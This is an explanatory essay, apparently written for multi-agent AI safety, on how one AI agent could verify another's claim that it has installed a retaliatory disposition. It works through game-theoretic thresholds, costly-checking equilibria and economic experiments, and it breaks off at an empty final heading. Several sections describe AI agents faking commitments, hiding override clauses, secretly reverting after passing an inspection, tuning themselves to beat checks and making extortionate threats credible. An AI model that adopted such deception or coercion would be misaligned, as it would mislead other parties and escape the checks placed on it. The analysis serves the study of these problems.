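# Verifying that another AI agent has truly installed a retaliatory disposition

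## Why a claim to retaliate needs proof

Deterrence means preventing an attack by giving the would-be attacker reason to expect a damaging response. Economists and nuclear strategists worked out most of its theory for people and states. AI researchers have since applied it to AI agents, programs that pursue goals through their own actions. These agents already do work in which interests conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle.

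An AI agent may be able to rewrite itself, which people and states cannot do. Instead of promising to retaliate, it could make itself into an agent that does. A *retaliatory disposition* is a lasting feature that makes an agent retaliate when a stated event, the *trigger*, occurs, even if doing so does its other goals more harm than good. The agent that says it has installed one is the *claimant*. The agent that must decide whether to believe this, usually the one that would suffer the retaliation, is the *verifier*. A commitment is *credible* if others believe that the agent will carry it out. A claimant wants to be believed whether or not it has made the change, so the verifier cannot rely on the claim alone.

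### The credibility problem

A threat of retaliation is meant to deter an attack. Once the attack has happened, the threat has failed, and carrying it out usually leaves the retaliator worse off. Game theorists raised this objection during the Cold War against mutually assured destruction, the policy under which each superpower promised to answer a nuclear first strike with a devastating one of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry reconstructs their argument that a president whose country is already in ruins cannot restore it by blowing up the rest of the world. The other side can foresee this and ignore the threat.

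A small example shows the structure. The verifier chooses whether to attack, and if it attacks, the claimant chooses whether to retaliate.

| What happens | Verifier gets | Claimant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier attacks, claimant does not retaliate | +10 | −20 |
| Verifier attacks, claimant retaliates | −40 | −25 |

Once attacked, the claimant finishes at −20 if it absorbs the attack and at −25 if it retaliates. An ordinary claimant, one that cares only about these payoffs, absorbs it. The verifier can predict this, so it attacks, since attacking yields +10 and not attacking yields 0. An announcement by the claimant that it will retaliate is what game theorists call cheap talk. It changes none of the payoffs, so it gives the verifier no reason to change its mind.

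In another pair of plans, the verifier holds back and the claimant plans to retaliate against any attack. This pair is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing its plan alone. But the claimant loses nothing by planning to retaliate only because the verifier never attacks. Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring *subgame perfection*: each player's plan must be its best choice from every possible point in the game, including points that play never reaches. After an attack, retaliation is not the claimant's best choice, so the plan fails this requirement. In its research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation concludes more generally that rational agents who meet only once do not carry out such threats.

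Now suppose the claimant has installed a retaliatory disposition and the verifier knows it. An attack would give the verifier −40, so it doesn't attack, and the claimant ends at 0 instead of −20. By the goals it had before the change, the claimant gains 20 by giving up the freedom to act on those goals after an attack.

A retaliatory disposition benefits the claimant only if the verifier believes in it. If the disposition is real but the verifier doesn't believe in it, the verifier attacks, the claimant retaliates, and the claimant finishes at −25, which is 5 worse than if it had not changed itself. The Soviet leaders in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* make this mistake when they build an automatic doomsday machine and keep it secret. A claimant that only pretends finishes at 0 if the verifier believes it and at −20 otherwise. So for any given belief on the verifier's part, pretending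 is at least as good for the claimant as the real change, and sometimes better. The real change is worth making only if it affects what the verifier believes, and an announcement alone cannot make it do so, since pretenders would make the same announcement.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a self-modifying system would normally protect its utility function, the measure of what it is trying to achieve, from alteration. One exception he listed was a system that wants to make its threats credible, which "might add a term which encourages revenge even if it is costly." Such a term may deter an attack, provided the other side believes it is there. Omohundro made the strategy depend on that belief, and he remarked that disclosing the term believably brings its own complexities, which he did not pursue.

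Some economists have explained human anger as a way of making threats credible, including Jack Hirshleifer in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) and Robert Frank, who built a formal model of the idea. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* provides experimental support. People dividing a sum of money offered more to a partner who demanded 70% if the demand came with an angry face, but the face made no difference when the partner demanded an even split. The Effective Altruism Foundation observes that AI systems have no such evolved signals.

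A verifier also can't assume that every claimant started out with no disposition to retaliate. Jesse Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that training which ranks agents against their rivals can favour spite, because an agent may improve its rank by giving up some of its own score to lower a competitor's. An agent trained this way might retaliate without having installed anything, which gives the verifier some reason for caution even when the claim itself provides no evidence.

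### What the claimant may have changed

"I will retaliate" can describe quite different facts about an agent, and evidence for one of them may not support another at all.

A claim to retaliate may be only an *announced intention* that leaves the claimant unchanged. In that case, the verifier can look only at conduct. An agent that has retaliated at a loss before may have a reputation to maintain, and repeated dealings are a standard way to build credibility. Anni Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, gives a good reason to discount such a record. If the stakes grow over time, an agent benefits from keeping its word while they are low, however it means to behave later. And where one side could wipe out the other, reputation gives an agent little reason to keep its word, because few later dealings may remain.

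A claimant with a *changed preference* still weighs costs and benefits, but with altered weights, as with Omohundro's revenge term. In the example, retaliating lowers the claimant's payoff from −20 to −25, so the term must be worth more than 5 for it to retaliate. A term worth 6 is enough, but if something raises the cost of retaliating to 8, the claimant does nothing. So the verifier has to learn whether the term exists, how large it is, and what competes with it. This may be hard even for a system with an explicit utility function. The Effective Altruism Foundation thinks advanced systems are unlikely to have easily identifiable goals, so they would have to signal their goals through their actions.

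A preference for revenge can also depend on the claimant's state of mind. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, model anger as a reaction to disappointment. In their model a player's frustration, F, is the gap between the payoff it expected and the best payoff still open to it, and the player maximises

own payoff − θ × F × other player's payoff,

where θ measures how strongly frustration turns into a wish to hurt the other side. Put the example's numbers in. A claimant that expected peace can now do no better than −20, so F is 20. Retaliation lowers the verifier's payoff by 50, from +10 to −40, and costs the claimant 5. The claimant therefore retaliates if θ × 20 × 50 is greater than 5, that is, if θ is above 0.005. But a claimant with the same θ that saw the attack coming has an F of zero, and it lets the attack pass. A verifier that had measured θ correctly could still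 predict the wrong response.

In the same model, a threat can affect behavior even if it isn't binding. If the threatener thinks the other side believes the threat, the threatener expects peace, and an attack then makes it angrier. Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the model on people and found that threats sent before play shifted both sides' expectations, made costly punishment more common and deterred the player who received them. This is decent evidence about people, but it applies to an AI agent only if something in the agent works as frustration does in the model, which the verifier would have to establish separately.

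An agent with a *fixed rule* retaliates whenever the trigger occurs, without weighing whether to. Its behaviour then depends on how the rule defines the trigger, what exceptions it has and whether any other part of the system can overrule it. In hand-written software, someone can check these details by reading the code. Many AI agents instead run on a *learned policy*, behaviour stored in the trained weights of a neural network, and there may be no line of code that states the rule. Leskelä expected that systems built this way might stay about as opaque to one another as human brains are. Even when a rule is readable, the agent may not follow it. The Effective Altruism Foundation imagines two robots that show each other their programs but act by pressing a button. Unless something confirms that the program's output controls the button press, a robot may act against its program.

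Finally, the claimant may have built an *automatic device* that retaliates without any further decision from it. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders could no longer order one. The evidence for such a device is largely physical, such as its sensors, the links from sensors to weapons and the absence of an off switch. Leskelä rates simple devices as well suited to destructive threats because outsiders can see how they work, though the Soviet Union lost much of that advantage by hardly mentioning Perimeter to outsiders. She also warns that a clever agent may have left itself a way out by arranging the surroundings of an honest-looking device. Hammond and colleagues note that such a commitment may be credible only so far as no human can intervene, which creates an incentive to hand the decision to machines.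 Doing so also removes the person who might have caught a false alarm. This matters because, according to Leskelä, nuclear deterrence has already led to mistaken near-launches over unforeseen events such as odd weather.

### Deterrence and extortion

A threat made to extort something must be just as credible, and can be made so by the same means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a landowner who threatens to build a foul-smelling sewage plant beside a neighbour's land unless the neighbour sells. The threat is not credible at first, because the plant would hurt the landowner too. It becomes credible when the landowner signs a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage, with an escape clause that releases him only if he obtains the extra land.

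The landowner's commitment differs from deterrence in its trigger. A retaliatory disposition responds to an attack, so the verifier can stay safe by doing nothing, whereas the landowner responds to a refusal and so punishes the neighbour for doing nothing. The wording of the trigger therefore needs as much scrutiny as the response, because a claimant that counts a refusal to trade as an "attack" is practising extortion.

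Hammond and colleagues accept that agents could use commitments to coerce others or to defend themselves against coercion, and better means of proof help with both. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could lead agents to make threats more often, increasing the overall losses from conflict. Leskelä sees a partial safeguard when proof requires the target's cooperation, because the target of extortion can decline to examine the proof, and a threat that nobody has examined may not be worth making.

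The verifier in the example is similarly tempted to refuse all evidence. If it could make that refusal known in advance, an ordinary claimant would have no reason to change itself, and the verifier could collect its +10. But the refusal has to come before the change. If the claimant may already have installed the disposition, a verifier that ignores the evidence risks losing 40.

### How a claim can be false or hollow

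The simplest deception is *mimicry*, in which the claimant shows the outward signs of the disposition without having it. According to Cold War anecdotes, which may be untrue, President Nixon had the CIA try to convince the Soviet Union that he was insane or often drunk, so that it would expect him to retaliate even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. This method requires changing only the Soviet Union's beliefs about Nixon, so he would not need to acquire the disposition himself.

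An *override clause* is a hidden exception that stops the retaliation in some circumstances, and it works only while the verifier is unaware of it. For example, a claimant's program might strike back at every small provocation a verifier can stage, but cancel the strike whenever the expected loss passes a certain figure. The verifier's tests would not reveal the exception, which would take effect only in a serious attack. The landowner's escape clause is different because the neighbour knows about it and it forms part of the threat.

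*Reversion* is the later removal or rewriting of a disposition that was real when the verifier checked it. A claimant might pass an inspection honestly on Monday and restore a saved copy of its earlier self on Tuesday. It has a motive to do so because, once the verifier believes the claim, keeping the disposition can only lower the claimant's payoff, by 5 if it is attacked, while secretly removing it leaves the deterrent effect in place. An agent that has come to value revenge may not want to change back, so its earlier self might have to arrange the switch in advance. The verifier could then correctly find on Monday that the disposition is real and still miss the arrangement for removing it.

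## How sure the verifier must be

The verifier has to decide whether to attack, and even a doubtful threat of retaliation can make an attack not worth the risk. It therefore does not have to rule out mimicry, override clauses and reversion completely. How much doubt it can tolerate depends on what it stands to gain and lose. The payoffs and probabilities used here are illustrations, not measurements of real agents.

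### The threshold

Let G be the verifier's gain from an attack that goes unpunished, L its loss from an attack that brings retaliation, and p the probability that the claimant retaliates. Holding back is worth 0. Attacking is worth, on average,

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is below zero, so the verifier does better to hold back, when

p > G / (G + L).

In the example game G is 10 and L is 40, so the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2. A verifier that sees a one-in-four chance of retaliation should leave the claimant alone, even though it thinks the claimant is probably bluffing. If the two figures are swapped, so that the verifier gains 40 from the attack and loses 10 if the claimant retaliates, the threshold rises to 0.8, and a verifier that is 75% sure of retaliation still attacks.

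In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) derived the same condition with the gain set to 1 and the loss to X, which makes the threshold 1/(1 + X). He advised the threatener to choose the lowest probability of retaliation that still works. A threat can fail because the threatener misjudged its opponent or the message never arrived, and carrying it out then harms the threatener. Retaliation can also happen by accident, as when a watchdog that is quick to bite burglars bites a passer-by.

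A claimant that took this advice might install a disposition that strikes with probability 0.25. If a verifier is deterred only when the chance of retaliation exceeds 0.2, this disposition would deter it only if it is more than 80% sure the disposition is real, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The claimant must also have no control over whether the disposition strikes. As Schelling pointed out, a threatener who says only that it *may* act admits that it has kept the decision for itself, and its opponent can guess what it will decide when acting would harm the threatener too.

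Low thresholds were a familiar idea in the Cold War. Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, said that 5% credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union, but that reassuring the allies took 95%. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) quotes this remark and disputes it. By the formula, 5% is enough if the attacker's loss is at least 19 times its gain, which is plausible for nuclear war. *Europe's Nuclear Deterrent* (Freedman, 2025) similarly says that the possibility of an American nuclear response was enough to make the Soviets cautious, even though it was never certain and the allies had reason to doubt it. The allies needed more certainty because they were relying on the threat for their own protection. An agent that relies on a claimant's threat for protection is in the same position, so the threshold for attackers doesn't apply to it.

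The formula also assumes that holding back costs nothing. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, drops that assumption. He defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike it would run in order to prevail, and calculates it as

R = (w + s) / (w + d),

where w is the value of prevailing, s the cost of submitting and d the cost of disaster. With s at zero this is G/(G + L). Any cost of submitting raises it.

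A penalty for backing down can greatly raise the risk of war needed to deter a challenger. In a game from Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014), a challenger gets 10 if it wins, −10 if it backs down and −15 if there is war. A threat deters it only if the risk of war is at least 80%. If the challenger got 0 for backing down, 40% would be enough. The game also has a tougher challenger, which gets −5 from war. It prefers certain war to backing down, so no threat of war deters it.

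To succeed, an extortionist must therefore convince the verifier more firmly than a claimant that only wants to be left alone, because giving in to extortion leaves the verifier worse off. False alarms also raise the verifier's threshold. If the claimant has a 5% chance of striking a verifier that has done nothing, holding back lowers the verifier's average payoff by 2 in the example game, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.24. A claimant with a hair-trigger device may therefore be very likely to retaliate but still deter less well than that likelihood suggests.

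### Four conditions for retaliation

Suppose the verifier has inspected a program that contains a rule to retaliate. Four conditions must hold for that rule to produce a strike. Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected program is the one in control | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| It has no override clause that applies | 0.8 | 0.72 |
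| It is unchanged when the attack comes | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| It is able to strike | 0.9 | 0.58 |

The product is about 0.58, so the same evidence should stop a verifier with a threshold of 0.2 but not one with a threshold of 0.8. If all four probabilities were equal, each would have to exceed about 0.67 for the product to pass the lower threshold and about 0.95 to pass the higher one.

The probabilities have to be conditional because the ways of cheating tend to occur together. A claimant that hides an override clause is probably also more willing to arrange a reversion, so the program is more likely to stay unchanged among claimants with no such clause than among claimants in general. A verifier that estimated each condition separately and multiplied the results would usually get too low a figure.

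The calculation also assumes that the attack would trigger the rule. Slantchev describes how an attacker can get around a deterrent threat with "salami tactics", a series of steps each too small to set it off. In his example, the Soviet Union sends military advisers to East Germany, then tanks for training, then a division to keep order, and ends up controlling Berlin. A verifier that can choose among attacks of different sizes has to work out p, G and L for each. It may find that the claimant deters an invasion but not the theft of some data.

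Even when the trigger is clear, 0.58 is a lower bound on the probability of retaliation. It covers only the cases in which the inspected rule causes the retaliation, and an agent that fails one of the conditions might retaliate anyway, unless it is unable to strike. The program actually in control may have a retaliatory rule of its own. An agent that has restored its earlier self may retaliate to protect its reputation, or because competitive training left it spiteful. If the claimants that fail a condition retaliate 30% of the time, they add about 0.13 and bring p to 0.71. To bring it to 0.8, they would have to retaliate about 52% of the time. A verifier with a low threshold can ignore this extra probability because the inspected rule already deters it, but one with a high threshold may be about to attack because it has underestimated p.

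### What a passed check is worth

The verifier gets its probabilities partly from checks, and a check is weaker evidence than its pass rate among genuine claimants might suggest. Suppose that 10% of claimants are genuine, meaning that they meet all four conditions, and that the rest are pretenders that never retaliate. A low starting figure is reasonable because claimants usually benefit more from pretending. Suppose also that a check passes 95% of genuine claimants and 20% of pretenders.

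Suppose 100 of 1,000 claimants are genuine, and 95 of them pass the check, along with 180 of the 900 pretenders. A claimant that passes is then genuine with probability 95/275, or about 35%. If the verifier should attack only when this probability is below 20%, it would have attacked before the check, when the probability was 10%, but should hold back after a pass.

Now suppose the pretenders find out how the check works and build themselves to beat it, so that 80% of them pass. Then 95 genuine claimants and 720 pretenders pass, and the probability that a claimant with a pass is genuine falls to 95/815, about 12%. The verifier has learned almost nothing from the pass, so it attacks. The check still passes 95% of genuine claimants, but a developer that reported only that figure would leave out the most important one, the share of pretenders that pass.

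The verifier holds back when the odds of retaliation, p/(1 − p), are greater than G/L. A pass multiplies the starting odds, here 1 to 9, by the ratio of the genuine claimants' pass rate to the pretenders'. In the example game that ratio has to exceed 2.25, so the check works as long as fewer than about 42% of pretenders pass. With the payoffs swapped, the ratio has to exceed 36, and the check fails if even 3% of pretenders pass.

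How many pretenders get through depends partly on the check itself, because they respond to it. *Test Design under Falsification*, by Perez‐Richet and Skreta (2022), studies which test is best when the tested agent can secretly falsify what the test measures, at a cost. The best test sets a stricter standard than the tester needs, but also passes some agents that fall short, to reduce their reason to cheat. In an earlier version of the paper, Perez and Skreta write that falsification may earn better grades but "devalues their meaning". They also found that the best test gives the tester at least half the value of full information.

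Leniency can help the verifier in the example game too. Suppose the verifier attacks claimants that fail the check and spares those that pass, so passing raises a pretender's payoff from −20 to 0. Suppose also that preparing for the check lowers a pretender's payoff by 13 and raises its chance of passing to 80%. If 20% of unprepared pretenders pass, preparing adds 60 percentage points to a pretender's chance. That gain is worth 12, less than the 13 lost by preparing, so the pretenders don't prepare and 20% of them pass.

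Suppose the verifier then tightens the check so that only 5% of unprepared pretenders pass, while prepared ones still pass 80% of the time. Preparation now raises a pretender's chance of passing by 75 percentage points, a gain worth 15, so pretenders begin to prepare. Not all of them will, because the verifier would then ignore passes and the effort would be wasted. More pretenders prepare until a pass leaves the verifier undecided between attacking and holding back, which happens when about 42% of pretenders pass. The tightened check therefore lets through twice as many pretenders as the original. To avoid this mistake, the verifier needs some idea of how much effort it takes to prepare a fake, as well as how often the check catches unprepared pretenders.

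*Dynamic Test Design* (2026) finds a similar limit when testing continues over time. More intensive monitoring can push the bad type of agent to imitate the good type, so how much a tester can learn depends on how much the bad type stands to gain by staying in the game. Once the tester is nearly sure, it would rather decide than keep testing, even if it had planned to continue. A claimant that foresees this only has to keep pretending until the verifier stops testing.

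If an agent refuses inspection, the verifier should lower its estimate that the disposition is installed, by an amount that depends on what else the inspection would have revealed. Clifton notes that the possibility of verifiable disclosure sometimes gives every agent a reason to disclose, because silence suggests that an agent has something to hide. But an agent that has the disposition may also refuse, because an inspection could expose a weakness that the verifier could exploit. Schelling saw the same problem with weapons, since demonstrating one to prove that it works may help the enemy prepare a defence.

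### When irreversibility matters

Strategists often recommend commitments that nobody can undo. Slantchev advises limiting one's own choices in an observable and irreversible way, with an automatic device as the extreme case. But Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) lists binding oneself irrevocably as only one of four ways to make a costly threat "sufficiently plausible". The threatener could also put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

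In the table, the conditions other than staying unchanged have a combined probability of about 0.65. If the threshold is 0.2, the disposition needs only a 31% chance of surviving until the attack, so proof that it is permanent would be far more than deterrence requires. If the threshold is 0.8, that proof would not be enough, because the total would still be only about 0.65. The proof wouldn't change what the verifier does in either case. Claimants may still offer the proof, because they often don't know the verifier's payoffs and can't tell how much proof will be enough.

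Proof of permanence changes the decision when the threshold is high and the verifier is already nearly sure of everything else. If the other three conditions each have a probability of 0.95, their product is 0.86. A 10% chance of reversion lowers this to 0.77, just below a threshold of 0.8, and ruling out reversion brings it back above the threshold.

Even a small risk of reversion can also matter over time, because the verifier chooses when to attack and the risk can build up while it waits. If the disposition has a 5% chance of disappearing each month, then with the table's other figures the total stays above 0.2 for 22 months. After that, the claimant needs either a fresh check or a disposition that lasts longer.

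The claimant's credibility is most at risk between the attack and the retaliation. If some part of the claimant still serves its old goals and can rewrite the rest, it can gain 5 in the example game by cancelling the retaliation. The chance that the disposition survives this interval could then be close to zero, however stable it was in peacetime, and the threat would fail even at a threshold of 0.2. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the claimant cannot change itself during this interval, but not that it can never change itself.

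## Why faked commitments survive when checking is costly

The share of genuine claimants depends partly on how often verifiers check. If every verifier checked every claim, pretending would never work and claimants would give it up. Checks would then find no fakes, verifiers would stop checking, and pretending would work again. Some fakes can therefore survive even if checks are always accurate, as long as checking uses some of the verifier's resources.

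### A game with costly checks

In the example game, installing the disposition now reduces the claimant's payoff by 2, and a perfect check reduces the verifier's payoff by 1. Every claimant says it has installed the disposition, because saying so doesn't reduce its payoff. The verifier can attack without checking, hold back without checking, or check and then attack only if the disposition is missing.

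| Verifier's choice | Genuine claimant gets | Pretender gets | Verifier gets, facing a genuine claimant | Verifier gets, facing a pretender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack unchecked | −27 | −20 | −40 | +10 |
| Hold back unchecked | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check first | −2 | −20 | −1 | +9 |

If a share q of claimants is genuine, the verifier gets 10 − 50q on average by attacking without checking, 0 by holding back, and 9 − 10q by checking first.

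In one equilibrium, every claim is fake and the verifier always attacks. With q at 0, attacking yields 10 and checking yields only 9, because a check would only confirm what the verifier already knows. A claimant that installed the disposition anyway would get −27 instead of −20, because the verifier would attack without checking. The payoffs are the same as if no agent could install a disposition.

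In a second equilibrium, the verifier sometimes checks and otherwise holds back. Both options must have the same expected payoff, so 9 − 10q = 0 and q, the share of claims that are genuine, is 0.9. (Attacking without checking would then yield −35.) Claimants must also find installing and pretending equally attractive. A genuine claimant gets −2 whether or not the verifier checks. A pretender gets −20 if the verifier checks and 0 if it doesn't, so the verifier must check 10% of claims for the pretender's average to be −2 as well.

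In a third equilibrium, the verifier sometimes checks and sometimes attacks without checking. The two options have the same expected payoff when 10 − 50q = 9 − 10q, so q is only 0.025. A pretender gets −20 either way. A genuine claimant gets −2 if the verifier checks and −27 if it attacks without checking, which averages to the same −20 when the verifier checks 28% of the time.

The 2.5% figure is a tipping point if claimants gradually switch to whichever option does better and the verifier responds to the current mix. When fewer than 2.5% of claimants are genuine, the verifier attacks without checking, so installing the disposition is a waste and genuine claimants disappear. Between 2.5% and 90%, the verifier checks every claim, so installing yields −2 and pretending yields −20, and the genuine share rises. Above 90%, the verifier stops checking and pretending does better again. The population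 ends up either entirely fake or 90% genuine, depending on where it started.

In the second equilibrium, the share of fakes equals the cost of a check divided by the gain from attacking a pretender, here 1/10. The cost of installing the disposition doesn't affect this share. If installation cost 10 instead of 2, more claimants would be tempted to pretend, but the verifier would respond by checking half the time, and the share of fakes would still be 1/10.

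Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, obtained the same result for people who pass themselves off as members of another group, such as minors who buy alcohol with a fake licence. When the target investigates some people but not all, the share of impostors among those who claim membership is

d / (l × (1 − p)),

where d is the cost of an investigation, l the target's loss from an impostor who gets through, and p the chance that an impostor survives an investigation. With d at 1, l at 10 and a perfect investigation, this gives 10% again. If half of the impostors survive investigation, it gives 20%. How badly the impostors want to pass has no effect.

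Higher stakes can make impostors rarer because they give the target more reason to investigate. Fearon found that this holds only when the target investigates some cases but not all. If the target cares too little to investigate anyone, or if so many impostors are willing to take the risk that it already investigates everyone, higher stakes attract more impostors. Neither side has to choose its actions at random. Impostors may differ in how suspicious they look, and officials in how much they notice, so an investigation seems like a matter of chance to the impostor.

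A check also deters no one if running it takes too much from the verifier's payoff. Checking is most valuable when the verifier's estimate is exactly at its threshold for attacking, 20%, where a free check would add 8 to its average payoff. If the check takes more than 8 from that payoff, the verifier never runs it, and only the all-fake equilibrium remains. If it takes 0.1, the second equilibrium has 1% fakes and the tipping point falls to 0.25%. A claimant that wants verifiers to believe it should therefore care a lot about how easy it is to inspect.

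### Whether the advantage survives

Economists have argued over a similar choice between equilibria since the 1990s. In their standard case, a firm commits to a large output before its rival moves, so the rival must settle for a small one. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that this advantage disappears if the rival observes the first move with even slight noise.

The result concerns *pure-strategy* equilibria, in which each side follows one definite plan. The same logic applies to a claimant. If the verifier is certain that the claimant has installed the disposition, and the check errs 1% of the time, the verifier will attribute any negative result to error and hold back regardless. The claimant can then save 2 by not installing anything, which would make the verifier's certainty mistaken. So there is no pure-strategy equilibrium in which the claimant installs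 the disposition. In the only one that exists, the claimant pretends and the verifier attacks.

A small cost of checking can also destroy the value of commitment, even when observation is perfect, because a verifier that is certain what it will find has no reason to check. Morgan and Várdy (2013) showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* that this happens in many standard games. The checking game fits this pattern because its only pure-strategy equilibrium is the all-fake one.

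Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which a player chooses between actions at random with set probabilities. When the noise is small, the game he analysed always has a mixed equilibrium close to the noise-free outcome. Their proposed theory of how players select among equilibria picks that one. The second equilibrium of the checking game preserves the claimant's advantage in much the same way. The claimant fakes occasionally, which keeps the verifier willing to check, and still averages −2, exactly what it would get if the verifier could see the disposition without having to check.

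Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. A leader chose whether to commit to an aggressive move, and a follower then chose whether to give way. If the leader committed, it earned 4.80 marks when the follower gave way but only 1.60 when the follower didn't. In the outcome that follows from Bagwell's argument, the leader does not commit, the follower does not give way, and the leader earns 3.20. In the mixed equilibrium with 10% noise, the leader earns about 4.60, so on that theory even fairly heavy noise costs it little.

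The main sessions had 120 students, 40 at each of three noise levels, half of them leaders and half followers. They played five rounds, each against a different opponent. In the noisy sessions, the leader hid their choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the opposite one on the outside. The follower had to respond before opening the envelope. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with 10% noise.

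| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders committing in the first round | Leaders committing in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Noise of 10% discouraged leaders from committing at first, as Bagwell's argument would suggest. They committed more often with experience, because they learned that followers took signals at face value. Followers in the noisy sessions stood firm against a signal of commitment in only 16 of 212 cases, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they ignore the signal and never give way. Without noise, commitment did not rise, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom with such a simple game.

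The experiment is strong evidence against the pure-strategy prediction for experienced players. Its support for the mixed equilibrium is weaker, because few followers saw a signal of no commitment, and their responses to it were half of what that theory predicts. A verifier also cannot count on noise being as harmless as it was in the experiment. The chips produced errors at random and at a known rate, whereas a pretender tries to produce the error that suits it. A verifier that trusted every passed check, as the students trusted their envelopes, would be easy to exploit.

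### How genuine claimants get a foothold

The tipping point is a barrier for the first claimants that consider a real change, because the verifier won't check them if nearly everyone else is faking. An older model of honesty has no such barrier.

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) asked whether a self-interested person would want a conscience, given that people trust someone who is known to blush when lying. His later book extends the argument to anger (Collins, 2012, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*). In the 1987 model, some people are honest by nature and the rest are dishonest. Any two can either form a partnership that requires trust, in which nobody can punish cheating afterwards, or work together in a limited way that gives no chance to cheat.

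*道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野 2021), a review in Japanese, gives a numerical example of the model. Two honest partners get 3 each. If one partner cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the honest partner gets 1. Two cheats get 2 each, and so does anyone who chooses the limited arrangement. Each person also shows outward signs of character, such as tone of voice, which others read as a score. Honest people score between 1 and 5 and average 3, while dishonest people score between 0 and 4 and average 2. A score above 4 therefore proves honesty, but between 1 and 4 others can only estimate the odds that a person is honest. Everyone wants a partner with a high score, so people end up paired with others who score about the same.

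In Frank's model, if signs of honesty were perfectly reliable, honest people would find one another and dishonest people would die out. Noisy signs let both types survive, even when reading the signs costs nothing. When almost everyone is dishonest, the few honest people who score above 4 on these signs can still recognise one another and earn 3 while everyone else earns 2, so honesty spreads. When almost everyone is honest, people trust nearly any partner and most cheats earn 4, so cheating spreads. The population settles somewhere in between.

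Cheats are certain to survive when checking has a cost. In 鵜野's version, reading a potential partner's signs costs 0.25. An honest person who checks and finds an honest partner gets 2.75. Once 87.5% of people are honest, trusting a stranger at random also yields 2.75 on average, so above that point nobody checks and cheats gain ground. The stable share of honest people lies between about 50% and 60%. This is higher than when reading the signs is free, because the cost makes honest people choosier about whom they trust, and the cheats, whose scores are lower, lose more from this.

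Frank's honest minority can grow from almost nothing because its members look for one another, and both benefit from scrutiny when two of them meet. A genuine claimant, by contrast, needs scrutiny from a verifier that would rather discover a fake and that won't check when genuine claimants are too rare. The claimant could bear the cost of the check. If installation costs 2 and the check costs 1, a genuine claimant finishes at −3, far better than −20. A pretender that made the same offer would finish at −21 if the verifier took it up. The offer therefore separates the two, provided the verifier actually checks and doesn't accept the offer itself as proof.

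Friedman and Singh (2008) modeled the evolution of vengeance directly and also found two long-run outcomes. In one, only people without a taste for vengeance survive, and there are no mutual gains. In the other, vengeful and non-vengeful people coexist and both benefit. The checking game is closely similar, except that its verifier does worse in the mixed outcome, where it averages 0, than in the all-fake one, where it gets 10.

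### When deception has its own price

Frank's dishonest people cannot get better at imitation, which is a serious limitation because the ability to fake the signs would also evolve. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models that evolution. Each agent has a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce its payoff more. Agents meet in random pairs to play a game, and types with higher payoffs become more common.

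When two agents differ in sophistication, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees its opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The opponent then plays its best response to that false belief. If the deception fails, or the two are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium.

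Heller and Mohlin proved that in almost all games, a population can be stable only if every pair maximises its combined payoff. If the game also allows players to punish one another, such an outcome is stable when the gain from deviating is less than the *effective cost of deception*. To find this cost, one divides the cost of each level of sophistication above the lowest by the chance that an agent at that level deceives an agent at the lowest level, and takes the smallest result.

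For example, if the only useful level costs 1 and deceives half the time, the effective cost is 2. An outcome is then stable if a deviating agent could gain 1.5 by exploiting it, but not if the agent could gain 3. If better detection cut the success rate to a quarter, the effective cost would rise to 4 and the second outcome would be stable too. Doubling the cost of deception would have the same effect. A verifier may therefore be able to protect itself by making fakes more costly to build, even if its check catches no more of them.

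Stable populations in this model usually contain no deceivers, because everyone stays at the lowest level of sophistication. In special cases such as rock-paper-scissors, agents at different levels can coexist because the more sophisticated ones use up their extra winnings on the resources that sophistication requires. The usual result differs from Frank's permanent mixture because Heller and Mohlin's agents see each other's preferences without effort whenever nobody is deceiving them. Heller and Mohlin stress how much depends on this assumption. A verifier of AI agents has to use resources to check even an honest claimant, so it should expect some fakes. However, a verifier that knows pretenders exist will discount what they tell it, which the victims in this model never do.

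### Refusing to check

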